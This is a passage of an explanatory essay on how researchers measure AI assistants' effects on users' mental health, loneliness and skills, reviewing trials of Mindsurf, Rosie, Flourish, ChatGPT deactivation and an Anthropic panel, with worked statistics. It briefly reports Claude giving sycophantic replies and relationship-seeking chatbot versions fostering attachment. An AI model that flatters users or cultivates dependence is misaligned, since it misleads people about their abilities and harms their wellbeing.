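To check a surrogate, a developer would need long trials, which have two basic designs. In an access trial, researchers give the system to a random group of people and compare them with people who don't get it, to find out whether people are better off with it. In a version trial, everyone gets an AI system, but researchers randomly assign how it behaves, to find out which behaviour serves users better.

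Ines's university needs an access trial to decide whether to pay for an assistant, and the company that makes the assistant needs a version trial to decide whether it should give hints or full answers. Suppose statistics students would average 70 points in May without an assistant, 66 with the version that gives answers and 68 with the version that gives hints. A version trial would show that hints are 2 points better, and the company could launch that version without learning that both versions lower scores. An access trial of the hints version would show the 2-point loss but not what to change.

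Participants' expectations and politeness are less likely to bias a version trial than an access trial. People in an access trial know whether they got the system, and someone who has just received a wellbeing app may report feeling better because she expected to, or to be polite. In a version trial, both groups have the same reason to be hopeful or polite, and they need not know that other versions exist.

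### Three trials of access

The best evidence that access to an AI product can help people for months comes from Mexico. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) reports a trial that used Facebook and Instagram adverts to recruit 1,964 women with at least mild symptoms of anxiety or depression. The trial excluded women with high household incomes or graduate degrees. A randomly chosen half got free access to Mindsurf, an app with an AI chat agent, a mood diary, guided exercises and self-assessments. The app draws on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and take up activities that improve their mood. The other half got the app six months later.

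Over those six months, the women with access scored 0.29 SD better on an index of depression, anxiety, stress and wellbeing. The gain was about 0.30 SD after one and two months and 0.25 SD after six. Across the three surveys, 50% of the women with access had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of the others. Severe depression was also less common among the women with access. They were about 5 percentage points more likely to have seen a therapist in the past month, so the app did not replace human help.

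Most of the women had stopped using the app well before the last survey. The share of the treatment group that opened it fell from 82% in the first week to 36% in the eighth and 10% in the last. A company that judged Mindsurf by return visits would have counted it a failure. Angelucci and colleagues think the women learned routines early, such as breathing exercises or a regular bedtime, and kept them up without the app.

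The trial also tested whether longer use would have helped, by randomly extending full access for half of the treatment group after three months. Those women spent 68 more minutes on the app, a rise of 39%, but were no better off. With about 490 women in each half, the comparison could easily have missed an extra benefit of 0.1 SD, but the result makes it unlikely that the main gain depended on people continuing to chat.

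All the mental health measures were self-reported, and the women knew whether they had the app. To check whether women were reporting improvement to please them, the researchers told a random subset what the study hoped to find, and this did not enlarge the effect. Some women may still have really felt better because somebody had offered them help. The effect was more than twice what experts had forecast (0.12 SD after eight weeks), which is a reason to want a second trial. Because the comparison group had no app, the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the AI agent and how much from the diary and exercises. A version trial comparing Mindsurf with and without the agent could measure the agent's contribution.

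A trial reported in November 2026 found that a chatbot named Rosie had no postpartum mental health benefit. Norell and colleagues published the trial in *JAMA Network Open*, and Gallagher (2026) describes it in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*. It enrolled 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups across the United States who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got access to Rosie, which a small pilot study, *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers*, describes as an app that answers questions about pregnancy, parenting and child development. The comparison group joined a book club that sent them children's books every month.

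After a year, the chatbot group did not differ clearly from the comparison group in depression, anxiety, sleep, emergency visits, postpartum checkups or contraception. It scored 0.23 points lower on a 27-point depression scale (95% confidence interval 1.05 lower to 0.59 higher) and 0.10 points higher on a 21-point anxiety scale (0.77 lower to 0.96 higher). Among those who were pregnant at the start, the chatbot group reported about 40% more pregnancy complications. This could be chance, since the trial had many secondary outcomes, or Rosie may have taught people to recognise symptoms they would otherwise have ignored.

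Lack of use can't fully explain the result, because 98% of the chatbot group asked at least one question. But the researchers paid 50 cents per question, up to $45, so some people may have asked questions to earn money.

The third trial tested Flourish, an app for students in which a chatbot named Sunnie suggests activities such as writing in a journal or paying someone a compliment. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three US institutions to the app or to a waiting list for six weeks. By the end, students with the app reported more positive moods than those on the waiting list (0.33 SD). They also did better over time on loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and a measure of flourishing. Depression, anxiety, stress and confidence in their academic ability did not change detectably.

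Two of the paper's authors work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. The other three, who led recruitment and data collection, declare no such ties. The team preregistered the trial, which limits how much anyone could have influenced the result, but the evidence is not strong. The six main measures that improved all had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. With twelve outcomes, a strict correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below about 0.004. That correction is harsh for overlapping outcomes like these, and the improvements are all in the same direction. Even so, a repeat of the trial by researchers without shares in the company would be more useful than further analysis of these data.

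### What the comparison groups received

| System | Participants | Comparison group | Last survey | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mindsurf | 1,964 women with symptoms | App after six months | 6 months | Mental health 0.25 SD better |
| Rosie | 400 pregnant people and new parents, mostly with few symptoms | Monthly children's books, optional contact with staff | 12 months | No clear difference in depression or anxiety |
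| Flourish | 486 students | Waiting list | 6 weeks | Positive mood 0.33 SD better, depression and anxiety unchanged |

People on a waiting list often improve without treatment. Gallagher describes a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, with 210 adults who had significant symptoms. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.13 points among people given Therabot and by 2.63 points among those on the waiting list. The 3.5-point difference may overstate how much the chatbot helps compared with ordinary life, because people who have been promised help next month may put off looking for it elsewhere.

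Comparing Rosie with a book club makes any benefit from Rosie harder to detect, because the book club may also help. If monthly parcels and a friendly study team improve a new mother's wellbeing by 0.1 SD, and Rosie improves it by the same amount, the trial will find no difference. Norell and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of comparison may have reduced the difference between the groups.

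The books probably aren't the whole explanation. Angelucci and colleagues recruited women in distress, and the app lowered their depression scores by about 1.5 points. The median score in the Rosie trial was 3 at the start, so the same drop would have halved it. The confidence interval rules out a drop that large, but perhaps nothing could have lowered such low scores by that much. The Flourish students weren't recruited for having symptoms either, and their depression scores did not change.

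The systems also did different things: Mindsurf taught techniques from therapy, while Rosie answered questions about babies, which may be useful without making anyone less depressed. Because the trials differed in participants, comparison groups, systems and follow-up times, we can't tell how much each difference affected the results. I expect Rosie would do better in people with more symptoms, but only a new trial could confirm it.

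A trial can avoid some of this ambiguity by using two comparison groups. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a study that assigned distressed university students to twelve weeks with a conversational AI platform, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. The AI group had lower anxiety at the end than the therapy group, a more informative comparison than one with a waiting list. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that the investigators still think such a system works best alongside other care or as an early step.

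### Trials of different versions

Researchers can answer both questions at once by adding a group without AI to a version trial, as the three-week sycophancy trial did. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no chatbot for three weeks. On one depression scale, both chatbot groups improved by about 0.45 SD more than the group without a chatbot. The differences on a second depression scale, and on anxiety and wellbeing, were not significant.

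The therapy chatbot and ChatGPT groups differed by only 0.03 SD on the first scale. With 44 people in one group and 60 in the other, a simple comparison has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 SD on either side. Either chatbot could therefore be considerably better than the other, so the result doesn't show that specialised design makes no difference.

MIT and OpenAI ran a larger trial comparing versions of a chatbot, with 981 people over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and conversation type (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. An early draft reported some advantages of voice that faded at high levels of use. The revised paper found no significant effect of any assigned condition.

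Roughly 327 people were assigned to each version of the chatbot (text and two voices), so a simple comparison between any two versions has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.15 SD. A large effect of voice on loneliness is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether having one for four weeks made people lonelier than not having one.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, that differed in how much they sought a relationship with the user. They made the versions by finding a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking, then adding or subtracting it in different amounts. The most relationship-seeking version joked, expressed emotions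 and claimed experiences of its own, while the least relationship-seeking version was cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to a version and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, partly because people came to find the relationship-avoiding versions more engaging. Helpfulness ratings barely differed at any stage. A one-day test would have overestimated how much people would keep enjoying the relationship-seeking versions.

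Attachment developed differently. People with relationship-seeking versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than people with colder versions did, and this difference grew over the month even as they enjoyed the conversations less. They also felt more understood, but that feeling declined from week to week. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern psychologists know from addiction. The comparison may be too strong for this trial, because most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access.

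Across the five versions, appeal and attachment both peaked at moderately relationship-seeking behaviour and fell at the extreme. Testing only the coldest and warmest versions would have underestimated how attached people can become. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 falls about a quarter of the way from neutral to the warmest setting, so the middle of their range is not far from real products.

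The team ran a second trial to test whether a month of conversations benefited people. In this trial, 1,506 others from the same pool had one conversation and answered questions a month later. Compared with this group, people who had conversations regularly for four weeks showed no discernible benefit in psychosocial health. This comparison is less reliable than the one between versions, because people who agree to 21 sessions may differ from those who agree to two.

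### Why heavy use and bad outcomes go together

The MIT and OpenAI trial also found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whatever condition they were in. The researchers assigned the voice and the type of conversation but not the number of minutes, so this correlation is no better evidence of causation than one from a survey.

Heavy users could be lonelier than light users even if chatting had no effect on loneliness. In an invented example of this, 300 of 900 people are lonely at the start. Half of the lonely people (150) and 100 of the other 600 become heavy users. Then 60% of the heavy users are lonely (150 of 250), compared with 23% of the light users (150 of 650).

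Researchers can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by comparing people who were equally lonely at the start. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week may become lonelier and also chat more, and no questionnaire from the first day could have recorded that. The chatbot might even have comforted her and kept her from becoming lonelier still. But heavy use may also be harmful, and this finding doesn't show whether it is.

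In the Rosie trial, people who asked more questions had higher anxiety scores but also slept half an hour longer. Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, notes that anxious users may have turned to the chatbot more often, or its answers may have made users more anxious. Among the Mexican women, those who used the app most did not benefit the most. Both comparisons have the same weakness, because users chose how much to use the chatbot or app. Comparing the women randomly given longer access to the full app with those who were not provides better evidence.

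### The effect of an offer and the effect of use

Random assignment usually determines who gets an offer, and some people ignore it. In Mexico, 87% of the women with access downloaded the app. The figure of 0.29 SD compares everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, including the 13% who never installed it. Statisticians call this the intention-to-treat effect. If the offer did nothing for women who never downloaded the app, the average effect on those who did was about

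0.29 / 0.87 = 0.33 SD.

A health service deciding whether to offer Mindsurf should expect the smaller figure, because some of its patients will also ignore the app. The larger figure is more relevant to a woman who intends to use it. Researchers should not calculate the larger figure by dropping the non-users and comparing the remaining women with the whole comparison group, because women who install an app may be more motivated than those who don't.

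Researchers often can't withhold access to a general assistant. Ines's university, for example, can't stop half its students from opening a free chatbot. It can instead run an encouragement design, in which it gives randomly chosen students something that makes use more likely, such as a paid account, a short lesson and weekly reminders.

Say 40% of students use an assistant for statistics without encouragement and 70% do with it. In May, the encouraged group scores 0.06 SD higher on the unassisted test. The encouragement moved 30% of students into using the assistant, so the effect per person moved is

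0.06 / (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.2 SD.

This figure applies only to the students whose behaviour the encouragement changed, not to the 40% who would have used an assistant anyway, who may be keener or weaker students, or to the 30% who refused to use one even with a free account.

The calculation needs several assumptions besides random assignment:

- The encouragement affects test scores only by turning non-users into users.
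- Nobody uses the assistant less because of the encouragement.
- One student's encouragement doesn't affect another student's score.

Random assignment can't guarantee any of these assumptions. If the weekly reminders also prompt students to revise, and the revision adds 0.03 SD, then only the other 0.03 SD of the difference came through the assistant. The true effect would be 0.1 SD per student persuaded to use it, not the 0.2 SD the university would have reported. The same error can arise if encouragement leads existing users to use the assistant more, because the formula counts their gains as gains by the new users. The second assumption fails if the reminders annoy a student so much that she gives up on AI. The third is doubtful wherever students study in groups, because they may all use one member's paid account, which would make the measured effect too small.

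Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) used a similar design in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*. They gave people in one group accounts with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi and asked them to discuss personal matters with the AI for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks. The other group used the internet and AI as usual. Attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points in the first group, but the study measured mainly how people felt about AI, so it doesn't show whether the extra conversations benefited them. Researchers need to record use in both groups to estimate the effect of use from such a comparison.

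### How many people a trial needs

A trial's power is its chance of finding a statistically significant result if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n) SD. For 80% power, the true effect d has to be about 2.8 standard errors, 1.96 to reach significance and 0.84 as a margin for bad luck. Solving for n gives

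n per group = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 16 / d².

Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD therefore requires 400 people in each group, and detecting one of 0.1 SD requires 1,600. Chandra and colleagues' calculation of 64 per group for a medium effect, usually 0.5 SD, fits the rule. The imaginary trial with 200 students in each group barely detected a gap of 0.2 SD, but if the true effect were 0.2 SD, a trial of that size would miss it about half the time.

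A test or questionnaire at the start can reduce the number of people a trial needs. If people's first and last scores correlate at r, adjusting for the first score removes r² of the variation in the last, and the trial needs only 1 − r² as many people. With a correlation of 0.7, it needs 51% as many. The wellbeing scores in the UK trial of personal advice correlated at 0.89 or more between sessions, which would cut the number to about a fifth. Correlations tend to be lower over six months, and a poor first test, like the one in Akgun and Toker's trial, barely reduces the number.

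A trial needs many more people if some of the assistant group don't use the assistant or some of the comparison group use one anyway. If 60% of the assistant group uses the assistant and 10% of the comparison group finds one elsewhere, the groups differ in use by 50 percentage points. An effect of 0.2 SD on users then appears as a difference of 0.1 SD between the groups, which takes four times as many people to detect. In the encouragement example, detecting the difference of 0.06 SD would take about 4,400 students in each group, and few universities have that many statistics students.

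Finally, if 30% of participants drop out, the researchers have to divide the number they need at the end by 0.7 to get the number to recruit. The table applies each change in turn.

| People needed in each group | Effect of use 0.2 SD | Effect of use 0.1 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the system as assigned and stays | 400 | 1,600 |
| With a first test (correlation 0.7) | 204 | 816 |
| With a 50-point difference in use | 816 | 3,264 |
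| With 30% dropout | 1,166 | 4,663 |

Recruiting extra people makes up for the precision lost to dropout but not for bias, which arises if the people who leave one group differ from those who leave the other. Reducing dropout is usually better. Angelucci and colleagues had women sign a pledge to take part, paid them $15 each and still had answers from 82% after six months. Chandra and colleagues lost 25% of their participants in five weeks. They paid for each part separately, so that people who left kept what they had earned, and they suspect that this made leaving easier. They ended with 89 people in one group and 60 in the other, just short of the 64 they had planned for.

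Payments to participants also limit the size of the trial a university or small laboratory can run. A trial with 4,663 people in each group would cost about $140,000 in payments at the Mexican rate. It would cost up to $770,000 at Chandra and colleagues' rates, which were $50 for the comparison group and $115 for the group that had to chat every day. A company with millions of users can recruit participants more easily. It may also need more of them, because the difference in effect between two versions of an assistant will often be smaller than the difference between using an assistant and not using one.

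### A zero average among Kenyan entrepreneurs

A trial large enough to measure the average effect can still mislead if people respond in opposite ways. Nicholas Otis and colleagues ran a five-month trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. They randomly gave half of them an AI mentor, built on GPT-4, that offered business advice over WhatsApp, and gave the others a standard business guide. On average, the mentor had no detectable effect on revenue and profits.

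The researchers then divided the owners by how well their businesses had done before the trial. Among the stronger businesses, those whose owners had the mentor did about 15 to 20% better than those whose owners had the guide, depending on the version of the paper. Among the weaker businesses, those with the mentor did about 8 to 10% worse. Because each half has its own comparison group, these differences aren't just due to struggling businesses tending to recover and successful ones tending to slip back.

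If the two halves are equal in size, a gain of 15% and a loss of 8% average to a gain of 3.5%, which is too small for a trial of 640 businesses to distinguish from zero. An exploratory analysis of the chat logs suggested that the weaker owners had asked about harder problems. If so, the mentor might do better by first helping them choose an easier problem, and a trial comparing versions of the mentor could test that.

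Detecting a difference in effect between two groups of users takes more participants than detecting an average effect. If the groups are equal halves of the trial's participants, the standard error of the difference between their effects is twice that of the overall effect. Detecting a difference of 0.2 SD between stronger and weaker students would therefore take about 1,600 people in each arm, compared with 400 for an average effect of the same size. Ines's university should preregister one comparison, such as students above and below the median on the September test, and recruit enough students to test it.

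## Studying people who already use AI

An access trial needs people who don't yet have the system, so it can't include Ines, who has had her assistant since September. For general assistants, such people are getting hard to find, because more than a billion people already use AI. Those who don't may distrust it or have no use for it, so a trial that gave them an assistant would be a poor guide to its effect on everyone else. It would also measure the first months of use, when people are still learning what the system can do.

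Researchers can study existing users in two ways. In a removal trial, randomly chosen users stop using the system for a period while the others keep it. In a panel study, researchers question the same users several times without assigning them to groups.

### Six weeks without Facebook

Researchers ran removal trials on social media before anyone ran them on AI. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials from the weeks before the 2020 US election. The researchers recruited nearly 20,000 Facebook users and 15,500 Instagram users, according to Northeastern University. A randomly chosen group deactivated their accounts for six weeks, and the comparison group deactivated theirs for only the first week.

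People who left Facebook for the full six weeks scored 0.060 SD better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, and those who left Instagram scored 0.041 SD better. By this measure, Facebook's benefit over those weeks was −0.060 SD, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 48th percentile. Only a very large trial could detect effects this small. An exploratory analysis suggested that the Facebook result came mostly from people over 35 and the Instagram result from women under 25.

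### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, used the same design with ChatGPT users. The team, mostly at Stanford, screened 7,900 people in the United States through Prolific, a site where people take part in studies for pay. The 625 who entered the trial used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, had held an account for at least a month, and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to go without AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 for one day.

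A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services. It also checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages, including those sent from a phone. It could not detect the use of other assistants on a phone, so the researchers relied on participants to report it. Among those who completed the trial's final survey, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group had kept to their assigned break.

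Very few of these people used ChatGPT mainly for company. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Losing or regaining a chatbot friend would therefore not easily explain an effect on loneliness.

| Two-week group compared with one-day group | During the two weeks | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
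| Loneliness | 0.10 SD lower | 0.16 SD lower |
| Sense of social support | 0.10 SD higher | Not asked |
| In-person contact | 0.18 SD higher | Not asked |
| Satisfaction with social contact | 0.14 SD higher, not significant | Not asked |
| Feelings of competence and autonomy | No significant difference | 0.18 SD higher on each |
| Emotional state | No significant difference | No significant difference |
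| Time spent working | No significant difference | Not asked |

The 95% confidence interval for the fall in loneliness during the break is about 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so the effect could be close to nothing or three times as large as Facebook's effect on mood. In short daily surveys, the two-week group also reported dealing with more people than the one-day group, and the gap widened as the break went on. The paper's abstract also lists time spent socialising among the significant increases. Averaged over the two weeks, that increase could be chance (p = 0.077), but the difference between the groups grew significantly from day to day.

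Participants' written answers suggest an explanation. In the two-week group, 7.7% of answers described turning to someone else for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking a relative for a recipe. Another 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions. But 42% described little or no change in their social lives, and 9% said things had got worse or were mixed. Zhao and colleagues also estimated that greater satisfaction with social contact after one week explained part of the later fall in loneliness. This evidence is weaker than the trial's main comparison because they assigned breaks but not levels of satisfaction.

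Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while minutes of daily use made no difference. The researchers suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years, so going without it changes more. That is plausible, but people who signed up early may also differ from later users in age, work or living arrangements.

The results two weeks after the break are harder to interpret. Participants could use AI again, and the two-week group reported using it for less time than the other group, but the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference in use. Either people misjudged their use or they had cut down on other assistants. The lower loneliness could be a lasting effect of the break or a result of continuing to use AI less. The groups had not differed in competence or autonomy at the end of the break, and the researchers think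 such effects may need longer to develop. The autonomy result was borderline significant after they corrected for multiple tests.

The team planned the trial to detect effects of 0.3 SD. With the precision it achieved, an estimate of the effect on loneliness had to exceed about 0.09 SD to be significant. If the true effect is 0.05 SD, any significant fall the trial found would be an overestimate. The researchers had also preregistered a simpler comparison of the first and last surveys, but instead used a model that includes all the surveys. They report that a version of the simpler analysis gave estimates of similar size. The evidence that a break reduces loneliness is reasonable, but a larger trial might well find a smaller effect.

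### Why the comparison group also gave up AI for a day

Giving the comparison group a short break is less simple than letting it carry on as usual, but it makes the purpose of the study less obvious. If only one group had to give something up, its members could easily guess what the researchers expected and answer accordingly. The short break also makes the two groups' experiences more alike, which should make it less likely that more people quit one group than the other.

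In exchange, the trial measures the effect of thirteen extra days instead of fourteen. This loss is small if the first day has little effect. The loss was larger in the Facebook trials, because their comparison groups spent a sixth of the period away from the platform.

A one-day break didn't solve either problem completely. Everyone could earn $22.25 for completing the surveys, but the two-week group earned a further $80 for staying off AI, and the one-day group only $5.71. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The larger payment is the most likely reason that the group with the harder task had the higher completion rate.

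The money could also have improved people's answers directly. If so, it should have improved their reported emotional state, which did not change significantly. The effect of participants' expectations is harder to rule out. People who know they have gone two weeks without AI may count a chat with a colleague that they would have forgotten in an ordinary week. Records of calls and messages, collected with participants' permission, would be less affected by expectations than a questionnaire.

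### A fortnight without AI after years with it

Suppose that giving up AI for two weeks really does reduce loneliness by 0.10 SD. It would be tempting to conclude that using AI had made people lonelier by the same amount. But a break has effects of its own:

effect of a break = effects of past use that reverse during the break + effects of the break itself.

A trial that asks people to stop using AI for two weeks can get the same result whether AI has made them considerably lonelier or hasn't affected their loneliness at all. Suppose three years with AI have made one group of users 0.30 SD lonelier. A third of this reverses within the two weeks, because they can start asking colleagues for help at once, but friendships they have neglected take longer to repair. Suppose AI never affected a second group's loneliness, but they treat the two weeks as an adventure and tell their friends about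 it, which makes them 0.10 SD less lonely while it lasts. The trial would find a 0.10 SD drop in loneliness in both groups.

Researchers could help separate these explanations by randomly assigning breaks of two, six and twelve weeks. The effect should grow with time if it comes from neglected friendships and fade if it comes from the adventure. The growing difference in daily contact fits the friendship explanation a little better, but two weeks is too short to tell.

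Short breaks also hide some of AI's benefits. Ines could put off a difficult assignment until she had her assistant back, but she could not do that for a year. She could also ask a classmate, who might get the answer from ChatGPT. A removal trial takes AI away from a few people while everyone else still has it, so it can't show what would happen if a whole workplace or university gave it up.

The $40 condition limits the result further, since people who depend heavily on AI for their jobs would probably refuse. METR had the same difficulty with programmers who didn't want to work without AI. Suppose 60% of users would accept the offer and would become 0.10 SD less lonely during a break, while the other 40% would become 0.05 SD lonelier, perhaps because they'd be stuck at their desks until late. The average across all users would then be

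0.6 × (−0.10) + 0.4 × 0.05 = −0.04 SD.

A trial that recruits only users willing to take part would produce a result of −0.10. Raising the payment would bring in more of the reluctant users, but people might join for the money and secretly use AI.

Loneliness is also only one part of a person's wellbeing. Working hours did not change, but Zhao and colleagues did not measure how much work people did in those hours or how good it was. Someone who insists on payment before giving up AI for a week presumably benefits from it, and a loneliness scale doesn't measure that benefit. The researchers consider complete abstention neither practical nor desirable for most people, and recommend designing assistants that support contact between people, which the trial did not test. An assistant that suggested Ines take a question to her study group might have some of the same effect as abstaining without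 her losing its help, or it might just irritate her.

### Claude users in March and September

Panel studies don't require people to give anything up, so they can run for much longer, but researchers don't assign who uses AI or how. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) describes a panel of Claude users that combined questionnaires with interviews and usage records. According to Huxiu's (虎嗅网) *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese digest of the full 47-page report, 2,192 people took part in March and 624 of them answered again in September.

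Anthropic measured life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships. It also asked how deliberately people used AI, meaning whether they had thought about using it and felt in control of how much they used it. In March, 86% agreed that their use was a considered choice, but 38% said they sometimes used AI out of habit rather than need.

| Wellbeing measure | Correlation with deliberate use |
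|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | 0.36 |
| Relationships | 0.29 |
| Capability | 0.21 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 |

Time spent on Claude's chat site, days active and number of conversations had almost no correlation with any of the four measures. Even the heaviest 5% and 1% of users did not score significantly lower, though those groups were small. Use of Claude Code was associated with slightly higher life satisfaction, possibly because people with higher incomes are both more satisfied and more likely to have the tool.

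The comparison favours deliberate use, because people rated it in the same questionnaire as their wellbeing, while the amount of use came from Anthropic's records. Somebody who gives high marks to everything will appear both deliberate and happy. When Anthropic adjusted for this habit, deliberate use remained fairly clearly linked to self-knowledge and relationships, but its links to capability and life satisfaction weakened. The records also cover only Claude, so a person who spends hours a day on ChatGPT would look like a light user.

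The correlations also don't show what causes what. People who know what they want may find it easier to decide when to use AI, as Anthropic suggests, and lonely people may open it by reflex when others would phone a friend. A near-zero correlation with minutes of use doesn't prove that longer use is harmless. If capable people tend to use Claude more, and heavy use slightly reduces capability, the two effects could cancel out.

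#### The fall in self-rated capability

Between March and September, the average capability score of the 624 people who answered twice fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5. None of the other three wellbeing scores changed significantly. Agreement fell most for the statement that they were building new skills and knowledge, and Anthropic thinks people may have felt they were improving more slowly than before. Among those aged 18 to 24, the capability score fell by 0.27 points, three times the average.

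AI use may have caused the fall, but the panel provides little evidence that it did. Many young people start a course or a job in September and are surrounded by people who know more than they do, so the same students might have rated themselves lower without ever using Claude. Questioning them again the following March would help, because a seasonal dip should disappear by then.

A comparison group would help more. Suppose scores fall by 0.27 points from March to September among Claude users aged 18 to 24, and by 0.20 among similar people who don't use AI. Subtracting one change from the other leaves a drop of 0.07 points that the season can't explain. This calculation, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that without AI both groups would have changed by the same amount. That assumption is easier to defend when the groups match in age and occupation, but finding enough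 young adults who never use AI brings back the problem that panels were supposed to avoid.

Claude also changed over the six months. In spring, 8% of women's conversations and 2.6% of men's contained clearly sycophantic replies. By September, the figures were 1% and 0.5%. An assistant that praises people less could leave them with a lower and more accurate opinion of their abilities. The panel data are not enough to distinguish this explanation from the others.

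*Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (Ifeng 凤凰网, 2026) argues that AI should not be blamed for the drop, since changes in the amount of Claude use did not explain it. That conclusion is too strong, because everyone in the panel used Claude, and even a light user may hand over the tasks that once maintained a skill. The article also lists weaknesses that Anthropic acknowledges: the company wrote the questionnaires itself, and the questions within each scale agreed with one another only moderately (Cronbach's alpha between 0.60 and 0.69; researchers often want at least 0.7).

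Self-rated capability would be a doubtful measure of skill even with better questionnaires. In 535 interviews about skills, 80% of people described improving or gaining at least one, and 15% described a decline. Younger people reported declines far more often (25% of those aged 18 to 24, against 7% of those aged 45 and over). But people who had noticed a decline did not rate their overall capability significantly lower. Anthropic suggests they may be counting the AI's abilities as their own. The skill depended on AI in 69% of the descriptions of a new skill and 39% of the descriptions of an improved one. About a third of the descriptions of writing code line by line were of a new skill, and another third were of a task now left to AI. Testing these people without AI in March and again in September would have shown which of them could still do the work.

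The relationship scores did not change over six months of AI use, but this and the removal trial's result can both be true. The panel measured change between March and September, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured what happened when AI was removed. Most people in the panel were already established users in March. If AI had replaced some of their conversations with others by then, their scores would have been lower from the start and could have stayed level. In 578 interviews about relationships, 48% of people saw no change from using AI, and 7% said they now turned to it where they would have asked someone for help.

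Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells subscriptions, and a finding that the manner of use matters more than the amount gives users no reason to use Claude less. The company also chose the questions and holds the usage records. But it published an unfavourable result, a fall in capability, and acknowledged that it had no comparison group and had not tested anyone's skills. Outside researchers could best check the results by analysing the same records, with the main questions fixed in advance. Anthropic plans to study young people beyond its own users, which could supply the comparison this panel lacks if some of them use little or no AI.

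### Loneliness and chatbots over a year

A panel survey with several rounds can at least show which change tends to come first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for twelve months. It surveyed people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. The study examined the use of chatbots for company, which was rare among the people in the removal trial.

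In its simplest form, this kind of analysis fits two equations:

loneliness next time = a × loneliness now + b × chatbot use now

chatbot use next time = c × chatbot use now + d × loneliness now.

If b is positive, people who use chatbots more today are lonelier at the next survey than others who are equally lonely today. If d is positive, lonelier people later use chatbots more. Both can be true, and researchers could not tell them apart with a single survey.

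Folk and Dunn got different results from two measures. When they asked a single question about emotional isolation, increased chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. Answers to a single question may change more quickly when someone's life changes, or they may be noisier. The broader measure is more stable, so it could miss a small effect.

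PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness study finds* describes Folk and Dunn's theory that easy but shallow exchanges with chatbots replace better ones with people. The results only partly fit the theory, and Folk and Dunn warn against strong conclusions because their analyses were exploratory. Even when chatbot use increases before loneliness does, it may not be the cause. The widower from an earlier section might start talking to a chatbot more when he learns that his sister plans to emigrate, and become lonelier only after she leaves.

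Together, the panel study and the removal trial make it more likely that AI can displace some human contact, because they used different designs and their results agree. But the trial covered people who mostly used AI for work, while the panel study concerned people seeking company, so neither replicates the other.

### People who leave before the last survey

Both designs lose participants. In the September round of its panel, Anthropic heard from 28% of the people who had taken part in March. The fall in capability was measured in the same 624 people at both dates, so it did not result from unhappy or contented people leaving. But people who did not answer because they had stopped using Claude or were too busy with a new job may have changed differently.

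Dropout harms a trial more directly, because it can make two randomly assigned groups unequal. Suppose 400 students use an assistant, and a university asks a random half of them to give it up for a term. In May the students take a statistics test without the assistant.

| | Gave up the assistant | Kept the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Students at the start | 200 | 200 |
| Took the test | 160 | 180 |
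| Passed | 96 (60% of those tested) | 90 (50% of those tested) |

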